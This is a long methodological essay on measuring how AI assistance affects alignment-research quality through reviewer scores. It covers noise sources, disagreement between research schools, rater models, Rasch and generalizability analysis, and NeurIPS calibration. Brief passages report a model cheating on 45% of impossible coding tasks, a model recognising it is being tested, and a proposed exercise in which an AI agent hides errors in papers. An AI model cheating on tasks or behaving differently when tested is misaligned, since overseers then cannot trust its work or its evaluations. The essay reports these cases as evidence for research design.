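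People who use a chatbot know they are using it, so the trials usually can't be blind for participants. The interviewees described blinding the people who assess the outcomes as a partial remedy. Some trial designers chose more uniform participants to reduce variance, but this made the sample smaller or less like the population they cared about. In an alignment study, that choice would also lower the reliability of the scores. One interviewee pointed out that, unlike a benchmark, an uplift trial needs new participants every time someone tests another model. A team that gets an ambiguous result therefore can't easily repeat the trial.

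*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to carry out a common procedure with bacteria. Five had the internet, and the other five had the internet and ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, one of the five without the model finished, compared with three of the five with it. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about half the time if the model made no difference.

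Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for such studies, because people vary too much and the outcome is "too difficult to measure". They recommend recording many well-defined measurements along the way instead, and prefer an instrument reading to an observer's note that someone got a high yield. Several of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees similarly suggested scoring each step of a complex task separately. Alignment write-ups offer few equivalents of an instrument reading, so the recommendation is harder to follow there. Giving up on significance tests also does not reduce the standard error. One interviewee advised estimating the size of an effect, not just testing its direction. That seems the better response, since a confidence interval from −0.5 to 1.1 shows how weak the evidence is.

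## Random noise, shared error and disagreement between research schools

The calculations so far put everything except severity into one term, remaining disagreement, on the assumption that adding reviewers shrinks it, but only part of it shrinks. A larger panel reduces the effect of one reviewer's tiredness, but it won't reduce the effect of a sceptic's view of a whole line of research if the extra reviewers are the sceptic's colleagues.

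### Where the errors come from

Besides severity, four things can move a score away from a write-up's quality:

- Repeat noise makes the same reviewer score the same write-up differently on another day, because of tiredness, hurry or whatever they read just before.
- Stable personal taste is a lasting preference that a reviewer's close colleagues don't share, such as a soft spot for very simple experiments.
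- School disagreement comes from standards that a whole research school holds and other schools don't.
- Shared error is a mistake that every reviewer makes, such as overlooking a flaw that nobody in the field knows to look for.

Whether an error averages out depends on where the extra scores come from:

| | Same reviewer scores again | More reviewers from one school | Reviewers from more schools |
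|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat noise | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Personal taste | Stays | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| School disagreement | Stays | Stays | Shrinks |
| Shared error | Stays | Stays | Stays |

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised a similar division in their 2021 book *Noise*. They call differences in severity level noise, and a judge's particular reactions to particular cases pattern noise. Occasion noise is the effect of passing conditions such as fatigue, and corresponds to repeat noise. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an editorial that introduces the book to cancer specialists, count occasion noise as part of pattern noise and give the formula:

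system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

In the invented study, level noise has a variance of 0.5 and pattern noise has a variance of 1.5, so system noise is √(0.5 + 1.5) ≈ 1.41 points.

This division counts both a research school's views about particular write-ups and a reviewer's personal taste as pattern noise. That is harmless for an insurance company that only wants to know how much its underwriters differ. In a review panel, it matters which reviewers share a view, because that determines how informative their average score is.

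Shared error is part of bias, the average error, rather than system noise. The book's other formula separates bias from noise: mean squared error = bias² + noise². Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that an organisation can measure its noise without knowing any correct answers, by giving many people the same case and looking at the spread. Because this kind of audit doesn't use correct answers, it can't detect bias.

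Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, estimated level and pattern noise in 239,521 ratings of 193,128 papers by 12,649 specialists. The ratings came from H1 Connect, a website where invited specialists rate published biomedical papers as good, very good or exceptional. In the simplest model, the specialists' severity accounted for 26% of the variance in ratings and the papers for 18%. The specialists had also tagged the papers, for example as a new finding or as good for teaching. In a model that let each specialist weight these tags differently, severity and the personal weights together accounted for 61% of the variance, and papers and journals for 7%.

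The 61% is probably too high, because Ward and colleagues also report that the whole model explains 42% of the variance, and one part can't explain more than the whole. They added up the variances of the personal weights, which gives the right share only if each attribute score has a variance of 1. At least three-quarters of the papers had only one rating, and the specialists chose which papers to rate. Still, the personal weights seem real, because shuffling the attribute scores at random cut their share from 49% to 0.6%. The model treats every specialist separately, so it can't show how similarly members of one school weight the attributes.

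### Same-school and mixed panels

Suppose that the remaining disagreement of 1.5 in the invented study consists of 0.5 for school disagreement, 0.5 for personal taste and 0.5 for repeat noise. The same reviewers score every write-up, so severity doesn't affect the ranking, and the variance of a score is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The correlation between two reviewers is the variance that their scores share, divided by this total:

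- Two reviewers from one school share the write-up's quality and their school's view of it: (1 + 0.5) / 2.5 = 0.6
- Two reviewers from different schools share only the quality: 1 / 2.5 = 0.4

Quality here means quality across schools, or what a write-up would score on average if every school judged it. Averaging three reviewers from one school divides taste and repeat noise by three but leaves the school's view whole. Averaging three reviewers from three schools divides everything by three:

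- Three from one school: 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 1/3) = 0.55
- Three from different schools: 1 / (1 + 1.5/3) = 0.67

The same-school panel would still look better. Its members' scores correlate at 0.6, so the Spearman-Brown formula gives their average a reliability of 0.82. That figure is correct for measuring quality by their own school's standards, but too high for measuring quality across schools.

| Reviewers | One school: reliability implied by their agreement | One school: reliability for quality across schools | All from different schools |
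|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Any number of reviewers from one school does no better than three reviewers from three different schools. Error shared within a school shrinks only when schools are added, so a panel of six with three members from each of two schools reaches only 1 / (1 + 0.5/2 + 1/6) = 0.71. Alignment may not have eight distinct schools, in which case the values in the lower rows of the last column can't be achieved.

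### When schools react to AI help in opposite ways

In this example, each school likes some write-ups more than other schools do, but no school prefers assisted work in general. The comparison of assisted and unassisted work has a worse problem if AI help changes something that schools value differently. Suppose that school A scores assisted write-ups 1 point higher than unassisted ones, and school B scores them 1 point lower. If the share of the panel from school A is *p*, the measured difference averages:

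measured difference = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

| Panel | Average measured difference |
|---|---|
| Three from A | +1.00 |
| Two from A, one from B | +0.33 |
| One from A, two from B | −0.33 |
| Three from B | −1.00 |

Adding write-ups, or reviewers in the same proportions, doesn't change these numbers. With 30 write-ups per group, a study using three reviewers from school A would find a statistically significant benefit about 80% of the time, and a study using three from school B would find significant harm just as often. Two teams could publish opposite results without either making a mistake in the analysis.

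A balanced panel would find no difference on average. Readers might conclude that AI help doesn't matter, although every reviewer thinks it raises or lowers the quality of the work by a full point.

Drawing reviewers at random stops the research team from choosing the answer, but it doesn't make the average's meaning clearer. If the field were evenly split, three random reviewers would all come from the same school a quarter of the time. If 70% of the field belonged to school A, the field-wide average would be +0.4, and it would rise if school A hired more people, even if the research stayed the same. Reporting +1 for one school and −1 for the other is more informative than any of these averages.

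### Two standards in interpretability research

Some alignment researchers openly disagree about how to tell good work from bad. One dispute concerns mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of models. The team now works on problems it thinks bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measures progress by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety goal.

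The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only when these fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supported the change with Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model realises it is being tested, in which simple steering of the model's internal activity worked better than complex methods. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

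*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the way this standard selects research. Interpretability methods take more resources than methods that only look at a model's outputs, but researchers judge both by the same tasks. The work that survives is therefore whatever beats the output-only baseline, which may not be the work that taught anyone how the model functions. The post describes understanding and intervention as two scoreboards and predicts that the intervention score will crowd out the other.

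A write-up might trace in great detail how a small model stores a fact, without using the result for anything. A pragmatic reviewer would ask what task the explanation helps with and whether a simple prompt would work as well, and might give it a 4. An ambitious reviewer would ask whether the explanation is complete and correct, and might give it an 8. Each reviewer would probably give the same score again next month, and many of their colleagues might give it too.

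AI help could easily affect the two standards differently. Anthropic's automated researchers did well in a setting with quick feedback, which proxy tasks also provide. Assisted work might therefore gain more points from pragmatic reviewers, though nobody seems to have tested this. The division isn't absolute, because Google DeepMind's team still accepts curiosity-driven projects if they have a time limit and a proxy task to validate the result. The share of variance in alignment reviewers' scores that comes from such standards is unknown, and the 0.5 in the invented study is only an assumption.

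### Telling the kinds apart

A study can estimate each part if it collects three sorts of paired scores for the same write-ups. In the invented study, they would give these correlations:

| Pair of scores | What the two scores share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same reviewer, twice | Quality, school, taste | 2 / 2.5 = 0.8 |
| Two reviewers, same school | Quality, school | 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6 |
| Two reviewers, different schools | Quality | 1 / 2.5 = 0.4 |

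Each step down the table loses one component, and multiplying the drop by 2.5 gives that component's variance. The drop from 0.8 to 0.6 is due to taste and the drop from 0.6 to 0.4 is due to disagreement between schools, so each has a variance of 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. The gap between 1 and 0.8 gives the same variance for repeat noise.

Repeat scores are the least common of the three, and they make reviewers who remember their first score look more consistent than they are. Waiting some weeks and mixing the repeats in with new write-ups helps reduce this effect. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Kahneman describes people giving different answers to the same problem because they didn't recognise it.

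Comparing agreement within and between schools takes a lot of data. With one pair of reviewers from the same school and another from different schools, each pair would have to score roughly 220 write-ups to give the study 80% power to distinguish a correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.4. With 60 write-ups, the power would be about 30%. More pairs would reduce the number of write-ups needed, but finding no significant gap in a small study is poor evidence that schools don't matter. Researchers also have to assign reviewers to schools before they look at the scores. If they group reviewers who happened to agree, they will find disagreement between schools even in random scores.

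Discussion is an easier test. A reviewer who missed a paragraph will usually change their score when a colleague points to it, as happened with most of the large gaps in the LMCA test, while a reviewer who thinks the whole approach is misguided probably won't. But people also change their answers for bad reasons. Sibony gives the example of three people forecasting inflation, who move towards the boss's figure if the boss speaks first. Agreement after discussion is therefore ambiguous unless the reviewers wrote down their own scores beforehand and gave a reason for each change.

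Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend a small pilot study in which researchers examine each disagreement and ask whether it came from a mistake, unclear instructions or the reviewers' own judgement. Kraus and Kroll treat a disagreement as noise if clearer instructions would remove it, and as information worth keeping if reviewers had to draw on personal beliefs or experience to answer.

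### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with reviewers of chatbot answers in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*. Four language models wrote 360 responses to invented messages from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and addiction. Three certified psychiatrists trained together on the rubric for 90 minutes, then each scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities without knowing which model had written it.

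Agreement among the psychiatrists was poor. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.087, for whether a response was clear about the limits of an AI, to 0.295, for active listening. Disagreement was greatest for responses about hallucinations and suicide, where a bad answer could do the most harm, and smallest for those about attention disorders.

In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt the user and was fairly content if there was none. Expert B cared most about whether the response would lead the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could drive them away. Expert C emphasised cultural context, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the response reminded users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Few responses did, and C gave 332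 of the 360 a 2 for boundaries. The average boundaries score was 3.82 from A and 2.13 from C.

The interviews are good evidence that the psychiatrists applied lasting standards and were not merely careless. The statistics are weaker evidence than Jafari and colleagues suggest. Krippendorff's alpha treats reviewers as interchangeable, so a large gap in severity is enough to make it negative. The alpha of −0.203 for boundaries therefore doesn't show that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, as they claim. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that psychiatrist A rated 4, but also to 92% of all responses. C's score hardly depended on A's, and C's standard mostly amounted to scoring one rubric item more severely.

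This kind of severity would cancel out when comparing two groups of responses that both lack the reminder. If one group routinely included it, C's scores for that group would rise sharply while A's might barely change, and the measured difference would depend on how many reviewers shared C's view. Disagreement about boundaries did vary with the source of the text, from an average deviation of 0.92 points for GPT-5's responses to 0.65 for Llama 3.2's.

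Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. The study had only one psychiatrist for each approach, so it can't show whether C's standard comes from a school of psychiatry or is C's own. Each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so the study can't separate either influence from random variation in a psychiatrist's scoring. The harm scales are also unclear. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every quality but later treat high harm scores as a sign of more harm, which reverses the meaning of C's scores of over 4.7.

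They doubt that more training or discussion would have helped, because an expert would have had to give up a clinical philosophy. They recommend that experts declare their approach before scoring and that researchers keep scores from different approaches separate. An alignment study could also ask its reviewers to declare their approach.

### One quality or several

Whether to average such scores depends on what you think they measure. People who believe that a write-up has a single true level of quality can argue that alignment research is meant to help make AI systems safe, and its results will either do so or not, even if nobody can check yet. When one school calls a write-up valuable and another calls it worthless, at least one of them has made a bad prediction. Sibony similarly argues that if two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong.

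On this view, a school can have a coherent philosophy and still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues point out that 19th-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium they thought carried light, until experiments and the theory of relativity forced them to abandon it. A panel of reviewers who believed in the aether would have agreed closely and been wrong. If disagreement between schools is error, averaging their scores makes sense, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel even if nobody knows which school is right. Treating every standard as legitimate, by contrast, protects the bad ones from criticism.

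The opposing view is that reviewers are often answering different questions. A write-up can teach researchers a lot about how models work but be useless for controlling today's models, so a high score and a low score can both be correct. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of 103 datasets of scored arguments, takes this position about arguments in general. Logical soundness, persuasiveness and usefulness for settling a dispute are separate qualities, and an argument can have one without another.

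Combining several qualities into one average requires weights, and in a plain average of reviewers those weights depend on who agreed to take part. Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging a policy choice. Averaging can also hide the effect a study set out to find. If an AI tool makes alignment research more useful today but less illuminating, the two effects can cancel and leave the average unchanged, so the tool appears to do nothing. Kahneman counts only unwanted variability as noise, and told Nesterak that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical.

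Researchers often treat disagreement as noise without arguing for that view. Only 24 of the 103 argument datasets include each person's scores, and for three datasets the researchers excluded people whose scores didn't match those of the others. Excluding people this way raises agreement whether they were careless or belonged to another school.

The two views differ on whether reviewers would still disagree if they knew how the research turned out. Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability researchers both say that they want safe AI, so much of their dispute looks like rival forecasts, which some future result could settle. Until then, an average of their scores is a reasonable summary. Reviewers who value understanding for its own sake would still disagree after that result, and averaging their scores with the others would mix forecasts about safety with judgments of how much understanding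 is worth in itself.

Most reviews involve both objective and subjective judgements. Kraus and Kroll place scoring tasks on a scale from counting things anyone can see to making judgements that depend on personal beliefs. Judging whether a paper's numbers support its conclusion is more objective than judging whether its topic matters. For an alignment study, it seems sensible to average correctness scores across research schools and report importance scores separately for each school.

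### Errors that every reviewer makes

A panel drawn from several research schools exposes one school's mistakes as disagreement between reviewers, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the schools make. Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared mistakes on fuzzy tasks that they call hard to supervise, where human judgement is systematically flawed. Combining many related findings into one estimate of risk is such a task, whereas recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to judge.

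Other sciences face such tasks too, but often recover from their mistakes. Physicists dropped the aether because later experiments contradicted it. Psychology corrects itself less well because its hypotheses are harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get a safe chance to learn from an error, since the evidence against it might be a deployed system that causes serious harm.

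For a comparison of assisted and unassisted work, the important part of their argument is that reviewers may miss more errors in AI-generated research than in human research. They give several reasons:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves those that they don't.
- AI systems make mistakes that a person wouldn't, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test to the model under examination. Reviewers may not think to look for them.
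- Future arguments may use concepts that people can't follow.
- AI systems produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

Suppose, for example, that 20% of assisted write-ups and 20% of unassisted ones contain a serious flaw that should lower the score by 4 points. Reviewers catch three-quarters of the flaws in unassisted work but only a quarter of those in assisted work, and every reviewer catches and misses the same ones. Missed flaws then raise the average unassisted score by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points and the average assisted score by 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 points. Assisted work therefore appears 0.4 points better, although the two are equally good. Because the reviewers agree, a reliability figure would not reveal the error.

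Repeating the study may not help either. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that all seem to show that a model is safe but rest on the same unproven assumption, so if it is false, they all fail together. Ten studies of AI assistance would have the same weakness if their reviewers shared a blind spot.

The argument is mostly theoretical. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that current models make serious errors, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but they concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They report no measurement of how often reviewers miss flaws in assisted and unassisted alignment work. The scientists who judged reviews of papers from the *Nature* journals agreed more about which AI-written criticisms were wrong than about which human-written ones were, which is slight evidence against the argument.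 The argument is also about AI agents that do most of the research themselves, so it applies less to a researcher who uses a chatbot to check a draft.

Choosing better judges, training them and structuring their discussions could all improve human judgement, but Bowkis and colleagues expect these measures to be insufficient. Stricter instructions can even make judgements worse. Kraus and Kroll recount how a research team classified violence on television with rules detailed enough to produce high agreement. But the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights, so coders who followed them made the same error.

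Detecting shared error requires a source of truth other than the reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research questions that have since been answered, and tasks that specialists can check but less expert judges can't. They also propose having one team prompt an AI agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team looks for them. A study of AI assistance could adapt this by planting known flaws in both groups of write-ups and counting how many the reviewers miss in each. The count would be a lower limit on the problem, since the team can plant only flaws that it or its AI agent can produce.

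## Rater models that adjust scores for who gave them

Researchers can remove part of the noise in a study's scores after the reviewers have finished. If one reviewer scores everything low, they can estimate how low and add the difference back. A rater model does this for all reviewers at once by estimating the write-ups' quality and the reviewers' scoring habits together. How well it works depends mostly on which reviewers scored which write-ups.

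### Subtracting each reviewer's average

The simplest correction is to subtract a reviewer's average score from each of their scores. Suppose three reviewers score three write-ups each, without random error, and reviewer C is two points harsher than A and B. The table shows the results when all three reviewers get equally good write-ups and when C gets weaker ones.

| | True quality | Scores | Scores minus reviewer's average |
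|---|---|---|---|
| Equal batches: A and B | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 | −1, 0, +1 |
| Equal batches: C | 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 5 | −1, 0, +1 |
| Weaker batch for C: A and B | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | −1, 0, +1 |
| Weaker batch for C: C | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | −1, 0, +1 |

When the batches are equally good, the correction works perfectly. When C's batch is weaker, C's best write-up, with a quality of 5, gets the same corrected score as A's best, with a quality of 8. The raw scores put C's batch 5 points below the others, when the real gap was 3. The correction reduces the gap to zero, which is further from the truth.

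The same mistake can hide the effect of AI assistance. If some reviewers score only assisted work and others only unassisted work, subtracting each reviewer's average makes the measured difference exactly zero, whatever the true effect. With a milder imbalance, where half the reviewers get eight assisted write-ups and two unassisted ones and the other half get the reverse, a true benefit of 0.5 points shrinks to 0.32. Giving every reviewer equal numbers of both avoids the problem.

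Some reviewers also use a narrower range of scores than others. Standardising adjusts for this by dividing each corrected score by the standard deviation of that reviewer's scores, but it can badly distort the results when each reviewer has given only a few scores. A reviewer who gave 6, 6 and 7 has a top score 1.15 standard deviations above their average, while one who gave 2, 6 and 9 has a top score only 0.95 above theirs. If the first reviewer was assigned three similar write-ups, standardising has turned a trivial difference into a large one.

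Standardising is safer when every reviewer scores the same items. In *ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about Arabic, Amharic and Japanese proverbs, three language models all scored the same questions from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the proverb, naturalness, and the plausibility of the wrong answers. Krippendorff's alpha was negative in seven of the nine combinations of language and quality, and as low as −0.42. After standardising, no alpha was negative.

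Haj Ahmed and Grissom conclude that the judges used the scale at different offsets and did not really disagree about which questions were good. Only the first claim is convincing. For the wrong answers in Amharic, the judges' average scores were 2.38, 3.98 and 4.23, a gap large enough to push alpha to −0.42. But standardising the scores raised that alpha only to 0.00, and the rankings of each pair of judges correlated at 0.01 or less. After standardising, the seven alphas that had been negative were between 0.00 and 0.15, so the judges hardly agreed even with the differences in severity removed. The scores were also bunched together, which left little variation for the judges to agree on.

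### Random effects and shrinkage

A hierarchical model corrects for severity more cautiously. It starts from the score equation for the invented study and splits remaining disagreement in two:

score = overall mean + assistance effect + write-up quality + reviewer severity + interaction + repeat noise

The interaction is one reviewer's lasting reaction to one write-up, which includes both personal taste and the views of the reviewer's school. The researchers fit the model in three steps:

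1. They treat quality, severity, interaction and repeat noise as random effects, which means that each is a draw from a normal distribution with an average of zero and an unknown variance.
2. They find the variances that make the observed scores most probable, usually with a method called restricted maximum likelihood. A study with 60 write-ups and 12 reviewers then needs four variances and two averages, instead of a separate free number for every write-up and reviewer.
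3. They use the variances to estimate each reviewer's severity and each write-up's quality, and pull the estimates towards the average by an amount that depends on how little evidence there is.

The third step is called shrinkage. A reviewer whose scores average two points below everyone else's may be harsh, or may have had weak write-ups. In the invented study, severity has a variance of 0.5, while quality and remaining disagreement together have a variance of 2.5. If a reviewer scores *k* write-ups assigned at random, and we ignore other people's scores of the same write-ups, the best estimate is:

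estimated severity = (reviewer's average − overall average) × 0.5 / (0.5 + 2.5 / *k*)

The table compares the error variance that severity leaves in a score under three approaches:

| Write-ups per reviewer | No correction | Subtract the full average | Subtract the shrunken estimate | Share of the gap that shrinkage subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 67% |
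| 20 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 80% |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 92% |

Subtracting the full average does more harm than good until a reviewer has scored more than five write-ups. Shrinkage never does worse than either alternative if the variances are right. The number of scores per reviewer varies widely between real review processes. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on using lotteries to choose between proposals, simulates the Swiss National Science Foundation's process with 10 reviewers scoring 80 proposals each, and a computer science conference with 1,000 reviewers scoring five papers each. With the variances of the invented study, the model would subtract 94% of a reviewer's gap in the Swiss case and 50% at the conference.

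The model gets much better information when reviewers score some of the same write-ups. If A had also scored C's weak batch, A would have given 3, 4 and 5 where C gave 1, 2 and 3, and the two-point gap could only come from a difference in severity. With real noise, the average difference between two reviewers' scores on *m* shared write-ups has a variance of 3 / *m* around their true difference in severity, so its standard error is one point with three shared write-ups and half a point with twelve.

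The model shrinks its estimates for write-ups as well. A write-up that a single reviewer scored two points above its group's average gets an estimate 0.8 points above that average. If three reviewers' scores average two points above, the estimate is 1.33 points above. These estimates are sensible for ranking write-ups, but the model needs a separate term for the effect of assistance. Without one, it shrinks the write-ups in both groups towards a common average, and with one reviewer, a true benefit of 0.5 points is estimated at about 0.2.

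When every reviewer scores every write-up, the model's estimate of the assistance effect equals the measured difference in points. The model is useful when the design is uneven, and for calculating the standard error. With terms for write-ups and reviewers, it does not treat three scores of one write-up as three independent pieces of evidence. If separate panels scored the two groups, it also gives an appropriately wide interval, though six reviewers are few for estimating how much reviewers vary in severity.

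### Graded scales and the Rasch model

The hierarchical model treats scores as if they were temperatures. On a 10-point scale, though, the step from 8 to 9 may be much harder to earn than the step from 5 to 6, and a harsh reviewer can't score below 1. Ordinal models therefore work with the probability of each grade. In the many-facet Rasch model, a member of a family of models named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, a reviewer decides between two neighbouring grades at a time. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses this version for summaries scored on several qualities:

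log(probability of the higher grade / probability of the lower grade) = quality − reviewer severity − difficulty of the rubric line − threshold for that step

Suppose a write-up has a quality of 1, the reviewer has a severity of 0.5, the rubric line has a difficulty of 0 and the threshold between 6 and 7 is 0.2. The right-hand side is 0.3, so the odds are 1.35 to 1, and a reviewer choosing between a 6 and a 7 gives the 7 in 57% of cases. A reviewer with a severity of 1.5 gives it in 33% of cases. Each step between adjacent scores has its own threshold, so the model doesn't assume that the steps are equally large.

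The thresholds also show whether reviewers can use the scale. On a working scale, each higher answer should have a higher threshold. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) fitted a many-facet Rasch model to the scores nine language models gave social media comments on a ten-question hate speech survey. The thresholds for the questions about violence, genocide and dehumanising language were in no consistent order, even though the models agreed closely (alpha was 0.758 for violence). The survey's creators had found the same problem with human raters and had cut the genocide question from five possible answers to two. Alignment reviewers using a 10-point scale might have similar trouble, for instance if few of them give a 1, 2 or 10.

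According to Sachdeva and Boudol, Rasch modellers require invariance, which means that the rubric must work the same way whoever uses it. If the data don't fit, they differ from most statisticians in treating the misfit as information about the raters, the questions or the quality being measured, instead of adding terms until the fit improves. Raters from two research schools that want different things from a write-up would violate invariance, so for alignment the misfit may be the most useful output.

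*A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out that the basic model assumes all judges are competent and differ only in severity. A reviewer who gives everything a 6 has average severity but no ability to tell good work from bad. The hierarchical rater model instead gives each rater a second number for how well they detect differences. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) adds that the usual models hold a rater's severity constant, even though it may drift as they score more work or change with the person they are rating. Models that relax these assumptions need more scores, because they estimate more numbers for each reviewer.

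### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory uses the same variances for a different purpose. A generalizability study estimates how much variance comes from each source, and a decision study then calculates the reliability of designs that nobody has run. For the simplest design, in which *n* reviewers score every write-up, the formula is:

reliability = quality variance / (quality variance + (interaction + repeat noise) / *n*)

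This is the Spearman-Brown formula in another form. The theory becomes more useful when there are several sources of disagreement to average over. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, uses it because an auditor can't tell from a single intraclass correlation whether to run more repetitions, test more models, or both. An alignment study has a similar choice between more reviewers, more schools and more readings by the same people. If the remaining disagreement in the invented study is split equally between school, taste and repeat noise, and each write-up gets six scores, one reviewer who reads it six times gives a reliability of 0.48 for quality across schools. Six reviewers from one school give 0.60, and two from each of three schools give 0.75.

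*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied the method to scores for student writing. With two tasks and two raters, reliability was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters, although the AI raters differed less in severity. With a single human rater, students needed at least four prompts of each type to reach the reliability target. An equivalent alignment study would need each author to write several pieces, which would be expensive.

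Generalizability analysis can also show why a reliability figure is low. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) used a panel of AI judges, and only one quality had a figure below 0.80. Its figure was 0.60 because nearly all the systems scored close to the maximum, not because the judges disagreed.

### The calibration model at NeurIPS

The organisers of NeurIPS, formerly NIPS, have used a rater model for over two decades. According to *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014), a blog post from the weeks before that year's decisions, it goes back to one that John Platt, then an area chair, built in 2002. The 2014 version had three parts:

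score = paper quality + reviewer offset + reviewer's own opinion of the paper

The conference had 1,474 reviewers, and most had only about four papers each. Estimating every offset and opinion separately would have meant estimating more numbers than there were scores. The chairs instead assumed that each part follows a normal distribution, so they had to estimate only the average and the three variances from about 6,000 scores.

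The calibrated score removes each reviewer's offset but keeps their opinion of the paper, so it corrects for harshness but not for disagreement. Area chairs saw it beside the original score. The programme chairs also drew 1,000 random sets of scores from the fitted model, accepted the best papers in each, and counted how often each paper got in. Area chairs and programme chairs could then concentrate on papers that got in on only some draws. The previous year's chairs had tried adding reviewers' stated confidence to the model, but it didn't improve predictions on scores held back from the fitting.

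Reviewer offsets account for only 0.24 of the total fitted variance of 2.79, or less than 9%, so adjusting for them can improve reliability only slightly. If the chairs had known every reviewer's offset exactly, the reliability of one score would have risen from 0.46 to 0.50, and that of a three-reviewer average from 0.72 to 0.75. All four figures are probably too high, since the two committees agreed less than the model predicts. With four papers per reviewer, and without using the overlap between reviewers' assignments, the best estimate of a reviewer's offset is only about a quarter of the gap between that reviewer's average score and everyone else's.

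Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the inconsistency between committees came mainly from the opinion term, which calibration can't remove. They suspected that reviewers weight rigour, clarity, originality and significance differently when they reduce a paper to one number. They suggested that future conferences collect separate scores for these criteria and let the committee agree on how to combine them. A rater model that attributes much of the disagreement to opinion and little to severity is therefore useful mainly for diagnosing the disagreement.

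### When reviewers' scales are not just shifted

Every model so far assumes that reviewers' habits take a simple form. Wang and Shah (2018) argue in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that real miscalibration is far more complicated. One reviewer's 0.2 might mean the same as another's 0.1, and the first reviewer's 0.3 the same as the other's 0.9, so no constant shift can align their scales. They add that reviewers often give too few scores to estimate even a shift, and quote John Langford, programme chair of ICML in 2012, who found that normalising reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful". If his reviewers had only a handful of papers each and the method subtracted full averages, the table on shrinkage predicts that result.

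Wang and Shah prove that reviewers' scores can be useful beyond the order they give, although many people conclude that only the order is trustworthy. Their proof covers the hardest case, in which two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random, and each reviewer's scale can be any function that rises with quality. No deterministic rule, such as picking the item with the higher score, is always better than a coin toss. A randomised rule is always better if it picks the higher-scored item with a probability that starts at one half and grows with the gap between the scores.

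An example shows why it works. Write-up P has a quality of 6 and Q a quality of 5. A lenient reviewer would give them 9 and 8, and a harsh one 4 and 2. If the lenient reviewer gets P, the scores are 9 and 2, a gap of 7 in favour of P. If the lenient reviewer gets Q, the scores are 8 and 4, a gap of 4 in favour of Q. The gap is always larger when it favours P, because both reviewers score P above Q. One of the rules in the paper picks the higher-scored write-up 94% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, so it picks P 52% of the time if the two cases are equally likely.

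A method that makes no assumptions but is right only 52% of the time offers little benefit, and most studies will do better with an imperfect severity model and a reasonable number of scores. In *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews*, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2021) look for a method in between that can handle different kinds of miscalibration, depending on what the organisers know in advance.

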